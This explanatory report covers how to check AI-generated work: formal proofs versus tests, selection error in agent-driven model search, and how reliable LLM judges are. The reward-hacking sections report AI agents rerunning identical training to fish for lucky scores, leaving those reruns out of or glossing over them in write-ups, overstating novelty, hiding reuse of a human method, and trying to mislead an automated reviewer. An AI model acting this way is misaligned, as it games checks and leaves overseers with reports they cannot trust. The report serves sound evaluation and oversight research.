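The `requires` line limits the inputs, and the `ensures` lines set conditions on the result. The pages must have room for all the items, and one page fewer must not. Dafny passes these conditions to an automatic solver, which tries to prove that the code always meets them. The first agent's patch can't be proved to meet them because it returns 3 for 20 items, so the last condition becomes 20 < 20, which is false. In Lean, a developer can state the same conditions, but a person or an agent usually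 has to write the proof.

Specifications can have gaps too. Without the last line, the first agent's patch would pass the verifier, and so would a function that put every item on its own page. The `requires` line also excludes a page size of 0, so the proof wouldn't show whether the function raises the error requested in the issue.

Ma and colleagues tested how much specifications help on real code. They used LLMs to write a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks from the developers' patch and tests. Proving everything about a large project would be impractical, so they modeled only the functions that the patch changes and made explicit assumptions about some of the other functions that these call. They checked the assumptions by running the real functions on many inputs.

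When Claude received these specifications, the share of its patches that passed the tests rose from 85.0% to an average of 95.1% across three verifiers. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, which alone raised the share to 88.2%. When Claude had to write its own specifications, it did no better than without any. In a separate test, LLM auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications Claude wrote. They rejected the others mostly for leaving out part of the required behavior.

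In one task, for example, a Django form crashed when a user entered an enormous year. Claude extended an error handler to cover this case, so that the form returned the year as text instead of crashing. The patch's specification required only that the form return some fallback value when it couldn't build a date, and the verifier accepted the proof. But the patch failed the developers' tests, which require the exact text "0-0-0", which the form then rejects as an invalid date. In that run, 69 of the 498 patches with a verified specification failed the tests.

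Giving Claude a correct specification didn't help on the larger SWE-bench Pro tasks. Claude passed the tests on 61.2% of them without a specification and on 56% to 60% with one. Ma and colleagues suggest that the specification led Claude to focus on only part of the change it had to make.

They also compared formal specifications with structured English, which uses fixed sentence patterns such as "when a user deletes an object, the system shall clear its identifier". With the English versions, 97.8% of Claude's patches passed the tests, but only 80.0% also survived the auditor's search for faults. With the formal versions, requiring a proof in addition to the tests lowered the success rate by just 0.9 percentage points. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap left by tests.

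The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the two groups' patches were checked differently. The auditor tried to break the English group's patches with new tests. In the formal group, the verifier checked a separate model of the fix, and LLM judges decided whether that model matched the patch. Nobody tried to break the formal group's patches in the same way, so it is unknown how many would have survived. The English specifications also seem to have helped, since only 58.2% of Claude's patches survived the same kind of audit when Claude had no specification.

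### What a proof leaves out

One of the main theorems about the compression library lean-zip is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. According to kirancodes.me, a Claude agent ran the library on generated inputs more than 105 million times over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code.

It did find a crash in the part of the library that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the library then tries to reserve that much memory. A file of the same size also triggers the error in Lean's runtime mentioned earlier. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but it keeps the sum in 64 bits. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program can then read far more data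 into that space than it can hold, overwriting the memory next to it. The proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime works properly, so they couldn't have revealed this error.

The theorem also doesn't show that the compressor makes files smaller. It would hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. A single test that checks whether a large text file gets smaller would catch this failure.

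Tests can also check some changes that are hard to specify formally. Ma and colleagues couldn't build a useful specification for 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, mostly because the change only renamed or moved code. Their specifications describe the values a function computes, which stay the same after such a change. A test that calls the function by its new name fails if the name is missing.

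### Readability, security and purpose

Code can pass every test, satisfy its specification and still be hard to work with. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes building a small program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Spiwack wrote the specifications and left nearly all the code and proofs to an agent. The central specification was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack got it wrong at first. The specifications also put no limits on how the program reached its results, so the agent could write slow or awkward code. Once it duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a rewrite was correct. Spiwack had to read the code carefully anyway, and thinks that programming by hand would probably have been faster. This is one engineer's experience with one program, and Spiwack admits having services to sell.

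Security requirements are easy to leave out of both tests and specifications because they often concern things a program must never do. Suppose an agent adds a page to the shop's website that displays an invoice when given its number. Tests can confirm that the right invoice appears, and a proof could establish this for every number. But if neither the tests nor the specification includes the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, the page could satisfy both and still show any invoice to anyone.

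Neither tests nor proofs can show that a change was worth making. If the shop's customers wanted one continuous list of products, even a correct `last_page` function is wasted work. The people who run the site have to decide whether the change is worthwhile and whether they can maintain what the agent wrote.

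## What does a good score show when an agent has searched for it?

A test suite returns a pass or a fail, but many of the things people ask agents to build are scored with a number, such as the share of loan defaults that a model predicts correctly. An agent can try hundreds of versions and keep the one with the highest score. That score then reflects luck as well as quality, and the more versions the agent tries, the more luck is likely to have raised it.

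### From AutoML to agents that write code

Automated machine learning (AutoML) programs did this kind of search long before LLM agents existed. Suppose a bank has records of 60,000 past loans and wants to predict which new borrowers will default. An AutoML program tries many kinds of model and many settings for each, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Auto-WEKA, an early system that Ding and colleagues mention, chooses the model and its settings in a single search.

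The bank first divides its records into three sets. The program fits each candidate to the training data, say 40,000 loans, and scores it on the validation data, 10,000 other loans. It uses these scores to decide what to try next and which candidate to keep. After the search, the bank scores the winner once on the held-out data, the last 10,000 loans, which the search did not use.

An LLM agent can do the same thing by writing code, so it isn't limited to a preset list of models. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests this on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. An agent earns a medal if its score would have won at least bronze on the original leaderboard. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview earned medals in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt at each. With eight attempts at each, it earned at least one medal in 34.1% of them, but a real user would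 have to know which attempt to submit. In August 2026, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab reported in *ScienceFlow* that its agent had earned medals in 70.2% of the competitions within 24 hours, about five points more than the best earlier result.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies the idea to algorithms and mathematical constructions. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and tests written for the task rank the new versions. *ScienceFlow* reports that its agent, too, matched or improved on the best published results for several mathematical optimization problems.

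A score like this is a strong check because a program computes it outside the model, from answers that the agent didn't supply. In some tasks the score is also exact. If an agent searches for a short delivery route through 50 towns, the length computed for its best route is correct whether it tried ten routes or ten million. The bank's score is only an estimate, because the 10,000 validation loans are a sample of the loans the bank might make.

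### How searching inflates the best score

Suppose an agent builds 100 models that are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on 1,000 validation items. A single score has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126,

or 1.26 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore appears to be about 83.2% accurate, 3.2 points better than it really is. This is selection error, and nobody has to do anything wrong for it to happen.

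The overestimate grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks as the validation set gets larger:

| Equally good models tried | Overestimate with 1,000 items | Overestimate with 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

In practice the overestimate is usually smaller than this, because all the models face the same items and tend to find the same ones hard. If the validation set happens to contain many easy items, every score goes up, which doesn't help any one model to win. A model can only win by luck on items where the models' results differ. If ρ is the correlation between two models' results on an item, the expected overestimate for 100 models is about

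2.5 × √(1 − ρ) × standard error.

Two models that are each 80% accurate and err independently would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of items. If that figure is 92% instead, ρ is 0.75 and the overestimate halves to 1.6 points. Researchers have reused public test sets for years with less harm than worst-case theory predicts. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work that gives this similarity between models as one reason.

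A fresh held-out set removes the overestimate, because nobody used it to choose the winner. On 1,000 new loans the winner's expected score is 80%, though the measured score may be a point or two off in either direction. Each held-out set works only once. If the bank dislikes the result, resumes the search and scores the next winner on the same loans, it has begun to select on those loans too.

### Measured gaps

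Bertran and colleagues measured the gap between validation and held-out scores for Claude agents on eight machine-learning tasks. The two scores stayed close throughout the search on all eight. In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each model beat the best one so far, without seeing their scores. The gaps in that experiment were between 0.0 and 1.9 points on the five classification tasks.

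Such limited feedback also makes it possible to prove a bound on the gap. Suppose an agent may submit 50 models and improves on its best score seven times. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall in about 14 million different places among the remaining 49. The validation data can therefore have steered the agent to at most 14 million different models by that point. If N is the number of possible sequences and n the number of validation items, then with 95% confidence the gap at every improvement is at most

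√(ln(280N) / 2n).

The 280 comes from the confidence level and the allowance for seven improvements. With 5,000 items, the limit is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. The agents did at least as well with yes-or-no feedback as with full scores, which suggests they weren't relying on tiny differences between models.

Agents on MLE-bench have lost more to poor selection. According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. This somewhat overstates the loss, because choosing by test score also picks some submissions that were merely lucky on the test.

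The earlier study blamed overfitting, with agents adapting their models to the validation items, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noise. In many earlier systems, each agent chose its own validation data and reported its own score, so a model could win because of an easy split or a bug in the scoring code. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system used one fixed split for every candidate, hid its labels from the agents, and computed the scores in a separate program.

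The paper compares the two arrangements on 30 competitions by percentile rank, where 100 is the top of the human leaderboard. With self-reported scores, the agent reached 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days of searching gained nothing. With the fixed split, it reached 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. The paper's text gives slightly smaller differences between the arrangements, 13.0 and 18.4 points. Choosing the final model by the scores that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on unseen data, which is good evidence against overfitting in these runs. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fixing the split and how much from taking the scoring away from the agent.

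### Leakage and metrics that miss the goal

Held-out data doesn't correct every misleading score. It can also be affected by data leakage, which occurs when information about the answers reaches the model. Suppose a hospital has several scans of each patient, and a random split puts some of a patient's scans in the training data and others in the held-out data. A model can then score well by recognizing patients instead of the disease. Both the validation and held-out scores are too high, even if the agent tried only one model. Putting all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split fixes this.

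A language model may also have seen the answers during its own training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since most of their datasets are well known. Their agents improved over many attempts rather than producing their best model first, which is some evidence that they had not seen the answers. Data collected after the language model's training ended would be a better test.

A score can also be correct and still measure the wrong thing. If one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that never reports fraud is 99.9% accurate, and a test on fresh held-out data will confirm that figure. The bank would learn more from the share of frauds the model catches and the number of honest customers it blocks. However much data it has, the bank still has to choose what to measure.

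### Agents that reduced alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could use scores to make other models behave better. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods that each got about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained models on three to five benchmarks.

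Chen and colleagues designed the score so that an agent couldn't do well by improving on only one benchmark. For each benchmark they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

They then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that achieves 80% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 5% on another scores 20%, where an ordinary average would give 42.5%. If a method makes no improvement on any one of the benchmarks, its whole score is zero. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's performance in math, general knowledge or following instructions.

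For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used this benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer held-out data for those methods. They tested the chosen methods with Petri, an audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison, and the gains on the unseen benchmark carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the result didn't generalize. The gains on Petri and the unseen benchmark are good evidence that the agents changed the models' behavior and didn't just learn the benchmarks, although some of the scores came from LLM judges, and an agent can learn what such judges score highly.

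The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. But each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum biases the agents' result upward.

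They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agent was optimizing directly for the audit score, and the 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts, so selection has probably inflated it a little.

### Agents that fell short of a human method

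*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a much less successful attempt. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a language-model training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method.

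After similar training times, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. A more generous assessment gave 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. When their ideas didn't work, both agents reran nearly identical training and benefited from the random variation between runs. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both agents also presented their methods as more novel than they were. Epoch's researchers found this out by checking the work and reading the agents' records.

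Epoch then tried newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, but it based its method on a partial reimplementation of the human one without saying so, and still didn't match the original. Because of this leakage, its score was poor evidence that it could invent anything.

The agents in both studies had a score to work toward, so having one can't explain the difference. Chen's agents started from small models with much room to improve, and could try a method every half hour or so. They also didn't need new ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, and for power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a standard technique. Epoch's agents started from a strong baseline and had to find something new. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and judgment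 among agents' current limitations. However, Epoch tested only one invention and chose one already known to work, which is a high standard for the agents to meet.

### Reward hacking

Rerunning an unchanged method until it gets a lucky score is a form of reward hacking, earning a high score by satisfying the check without doing the intended task. The best of 20 reruns scores about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. This is selection error again, but here the agent causes it deliberately. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Agents can also cheat by writing code that produces the results a test expects without solving the problem, or by tampering with the scoring. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that it sometimes cheats.

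Chen and colleagues had a language model look for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods that their agents proposed. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 the agent reran the same method hoping for a better score, in ten it imitated the benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved each method. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

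In Epoch's study, both agents cheated. Epoch counted whole projects, while Chen and colleagues counted single methods, so the two results are closer than they look. If agents try to cheat on 2.4% of methods, a search through 150 methods would include three or four attempts. The true rate may also be higher, because the monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, and could have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

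Some precautions make cheating less rewarding. Chen's agents had to describe each method before seeing its score, and couldn't edit the description afterward to fit the result. Repeated measurement reduces the benefit of a lucky run. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that tried to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Each solution was measured over 200 runs, and an average of 200 runs varies only about a fourteenth as much as a single run. Repeated measurement doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the rules of the task, which the title calls "specification gaming".

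Another precaution is to check whether a second agent can get the same result honestly. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximize the validation score by any means. The agents often trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints their validation score was more than 10% better than their held-out score. Because the prompt invited this behavior, these figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. For each checkpoint, the researchers then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method no longer than 128 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, but no access to the validation data.

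The fresh agents did not reproduce the score for any of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, and they also failed for six of the other 64. The test therefore had a false accept rate of zero and a true accept rate of 91%. With only 38 cases, the real false accept rate could be as high as about 8%, or higher if checkpoints from the same run tend to fail together. The six false alarms are a reason not to treat a failed reproduction as proof of cheating, since a sound method may need more explanation than fits in a short paragraph.

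## How reliable is an LLM judging another model's output?

No program can compute a score for an essay, a research plan or a piece of advice, so developers often have a language model grade it instead. Here is a short prompt for such an LLM judge:

```text
Question: A coat costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?
Answer: $48, because 20% of $40 is $8.
Is the answer correct? Give a reason, then write PASS or FAIL.
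```

A good verdict would be "The discount applies to the original price, so 80% of that price is $40 and the coat cost $50. FAIL."

The developer could also have the judge give a mark from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. A rubric item covers a single requirement, such as whether the answer calculates the discount from the original price. A developer can add a reference answer to any of these prompts. If the discount prompt included the correct price, the judge would only have to compare two numbers.

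An LLM judge can mark 20 answers separately in 20 calls, while comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons and may still pick the wrong winner. However, the separate marks may be unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on answers to 5,000 prompts. The marks varied from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell a good answer from a mediocre one.

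### The early evidence

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) made the first systematic case for LLM judges. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

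The same paper found serious weaknesses in LLM judges. When pairs of similar answers were shown in both orders, GPT-4 reached the same verdict for only 65% of pairs, and Claude-v1 for 24%. When the researchers padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. On ten math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When it solved the problem before grading, it accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 20 trials, but it often copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. It accepted a wrong answer in only 3 of 20 trials when it first solved the problem without seeing that answer and then received its own solution as a reference.

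LLM judges have become much better at recognizing correct answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on difficult questions, and a judge based on GPT-4o scored about 57%, little better than guessing. By spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was scoring 96% on 350 of these pairs.

### How much of the agreement is chance?

Two people who choose between A and B by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this kind of agreement. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

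κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, for 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. On JudgeBench, the figures were 96.4% and 0.84. Norman and colleagues conclude that uncorrected agreement on MT-Bench overstates by 33 to 41 points how well judges discriminate.

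Chance alone can't explain such a large drop. With two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench as having three balanced labels (A, B and tie), but that would lower chance agreement to a third and raise kappa to 0.77.

The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The 84.9% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, but the kappa appears to include them. Suppose people call a tie on 16% of comparisons and the judge never does. The judge then agrees with people on 84.9% of the other 84%, or 71.3% of all comparisons. Chance agreement is 42%, so

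κ = (0.713 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.51.

That share of ties is realistic. In Zheng and colleagues' data, two people both named a winner in 479 of 721 comparisons. In the other 242, at least one called a tie, so ties made up at least 17% of the votes. Changing only how ties are handled can therefore lower kappa from 0.70 to 0.51.

The agreement and kappa figures for JudgeBench also don't match, though the gap is smaller. JudgeBench's labels contain no ties, so 96.4% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.93, not 0.84. Ties called by the judge, Gemini, could explain the difference. If Gemini called a tie on 5% of the pairs, and the 96.4% excluded those pairs but kappa included them, kappa would be 0.84.

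The 84.9% figure is reasonable to use for someone who only wants the better answer when there is one. If it also matters when two answers are equally good, a missed tie should count as an error.

Agreeing with people's preferences doesn't show that a judge can recognize a correct answer. On MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did (84.1% against 84.8%). On JudgeBench, where one answer is correct, Opus scored 95.6% and Llama 66.4%. Llama ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

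### Position, length and repeatability

Norman and colleagues also gave judges each pair of answers in both orders and ran the same comparisons several times. The table shows results for six of the judges. Position bias is how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The next column shows how often the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Repeatability measures agreement between runs, with a maximum of 1.

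| Judge | Kappa on JudgeBench | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Verdict changed with order (MT-Bench) | Repeatability (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.98 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.72 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 0.95 |

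Across all 21 judges, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its measured bias is low. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when the order changed, but its bias was only 0.020 because its changes in favor of the first answer and of the second nearly canceled out. Zheng and colleagues suggested running both orders and declaring a winner only if the same answer wins twice.

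Length bias seems to have almost disappeared. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, but they used only one pairwise prompt. A correlation also doesn't separate length from quality. If the longer answers in a set happen to be better, a good judge should prefer them. Zheng and colleagues used a cleaner test, in which they padded answers without adding any new information.

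A judge can be repeatable without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge tested, but nearly the lowest kappa on JudgeBench. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but right only half the time if the order was random. Statistics that don't use correct labels can't show whether a judge is accurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives the example of Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of internal consistency, which can rise because a judge's errors cluster together. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, therefore test judges in two stages. They first check whether a judge's scores stay stable when the prompt contains a typo, extra line breaks or a synonym. The second stage, which compares the scores with people's, is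 worthwhile only if the scores are stable.

Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning, partly to make the judges comparable. Judges that reason at length before answering may do better, particularly on JudgeBench's harder questions.

### Judging without a reference answer

Without a reference answer, an LLM judge has to know or work out the right answer itself, and judges tend to be too generous to wrong answers. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found this in tests covering three languages. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts, though that figure comes from the most extreme setting and is not typical. In a sample that people also graded, the changes mostly brought the verdicts closer to the human ones.

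*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much different kinds of help improve an LLM judge's balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so guessing scores 0.5. On 500 question-answer pairs, a judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Some of the gain from the reference answer is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge only has to notice the match.

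References can also mislead a judge when many answers would be acceptable. A summary can be accurate without resembling the reference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found signs that giving judges a reference made them flag more correct sentences as errors, but the effect was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

A reference can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 624 answers to factual questions and found that, when judged against references, 5 were wrongly accepted and 66 were wrongly rejected, mostly because the reference left out an acceptable answer. A match with the reference was therefore much more reliable than a mismatch. For 26 correct answers that the dataset had labeled incorrect, judges given only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges given retrieved facts instead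 gave averages of 0.65 to 0.78.

A judge that accepts everything can have high overall accuracy if most answers are right, like the model that never reports fraud. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale. All were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but their leniency rates differed greatly. The rate was 81% with the basic prompt and 52% with the longest, most detailed one, and changing the model also had a large effect. Anyone using a judge to accept or reject outputs therefore needs to know t and f separately.

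Judging agents introduces another source of error, because agents describe their own work. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judges accepted failed runs three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and the strongest judges did so about twice as often. Their verdicts depended far more on the agent's account of its actions than on the screenshots. An agent that failed to save a file but confidently reported success at the end was likely to pass.

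### Checking rubric items on long agent outputs

An LLM judge may do better when asked about one specific requirement than about overall quality. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests how reliably judges check such requirements. Each of its 2,458 items pairs an agent's output with one yes-or-no requirement. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 items, averaging about 7,000 tokens, and records of coding agents at work in the other 843, averaging about 49,000 tokens.

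In one example, a coding agent had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused, but explained that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. For one rubric item, an LLM judge had to decide whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge wrongly answered yes because the agent had kept the key secret, even though the agent had paraphrased the rule in its refusal.

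The best judges did about as well as people:

| | Best judge | Balanced accuracy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Coding records | GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 90.5% |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same people helped set the correct labels. Two groups labeled every item independently, and the researchers rechecked only the items where the groups disagreed. If both groups made the same mistake, it became the correct label, and a judge that got the item right was marked wrong. The groups agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.81. There are no ties here, and 0.81 is the kappa the formula gives for 90.4% agreement when two labels are equally common.

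Peng and colleagues had also removed about 6% of the original rubric items because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. The results therefore show how judges perform on well-written requirements and don't cover the separate problem of writing them.

Small error rates add up over a rubric. If a judge is right on 94.7% of items and its errors are independent, it will get all 20 items of a rubric right only 34% of the time. At 89.4%, that falls to 11%. An average over many items can still help compare two agents, but a single failed item on a safety rule may be worth having a person check.

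Peng and colleagues found that judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, or by adding requirements that the rubric didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding records but more permissive with research reports, so a judge's leniency in one area doesn't predict its leniency in another. Asking about several items in one call saved money, but on coding records every model tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items. Repeating the question and taking the majority verdict helped a little, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

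Using different models as judges may help more, but probably less than Peng and colleagues suggest. They report that the top three judges' errors overlap by 16% for research reports and 21% for coding records, which they call surprisingly low. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors, independent judges with these error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges tend to make the same mistakes. On a set of medical rubrics, three LLM judges repeated another model's mistakes 56% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

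### Changing an output to test the judge

A developer can also test a judge by editing an output in a way that should, or should not, change the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organization RAND that does this. The tool rewrites an answer to break the rubric, which should reverse the verdict. It also adds blank lines, paraphrases the answer, or makes it longer or shorter without changing the content, none of which should affect the verdict.

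Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four judges and four benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks where they tested both layout changes and paraphrasing, the layout changes generally disrupted the judges more. The judges did well at deciding whether a response was harmful, but much worse at marking school essays from 1 to 6. In the worst case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected mark to only 40% of the paraphrased essays.

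The tool can also edit the record of an agent's work. When it introduced violations into 16 records, three judges each caught 14 of them and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. When it edited 16 records to comply with the rubric, Opus and two others each recognized 15 as compliant, and Gemini recognized 12. These results demonstrate the method well, but the samples are too small to be a good basis for choosing a judge. A judge that caught 11 of the 16 violations could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 86%, and one that caught 14 could have a rate from about 64% to 97%. The other three benchmarks had only ten items each, so the 40% for paraphrased essays represents four essays.

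### Judging research proposals

Careful readers can usually agree on whether a report meets a specific requirement, but deciding which of two research projects is worth doing is much harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice on 60% of 92 pairs, while other researchers matched it an estimated 77% of the time.

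Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, using real ones as a starting point. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

Fable 5's score is weak evidence of any ability because the test had only 92 pairs. A guessing model's score would have a standard error of about 5 points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. The lowest score was about 41%, nearly as far below 50% as Fable 5's was above it. There is some evidence that Fable 5's score wasn't just luck, since it rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when the model scored proposals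 one at a time. But both comparisons used the same 92 pairs, which came from only 50 proposals.

The other 18 models that Baig and colleagues tested all scored within two standard deviations of chance, so they may have been guessing. The evidence that models do worse than the researchers is stronger, because the researchers' estimated score, though also uncertain, is well above every model's.

Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

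### What does accuracy mean when experts disagree?

The 77% figure covers only the clearest cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, close to chance. Counting only strongly confident judgments made after discussion raised agreement to 68%, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further. Someone choosing between ordinary proposals would more often face pairs that the benchmark leaves out, where experts have no consensus for a model to match.

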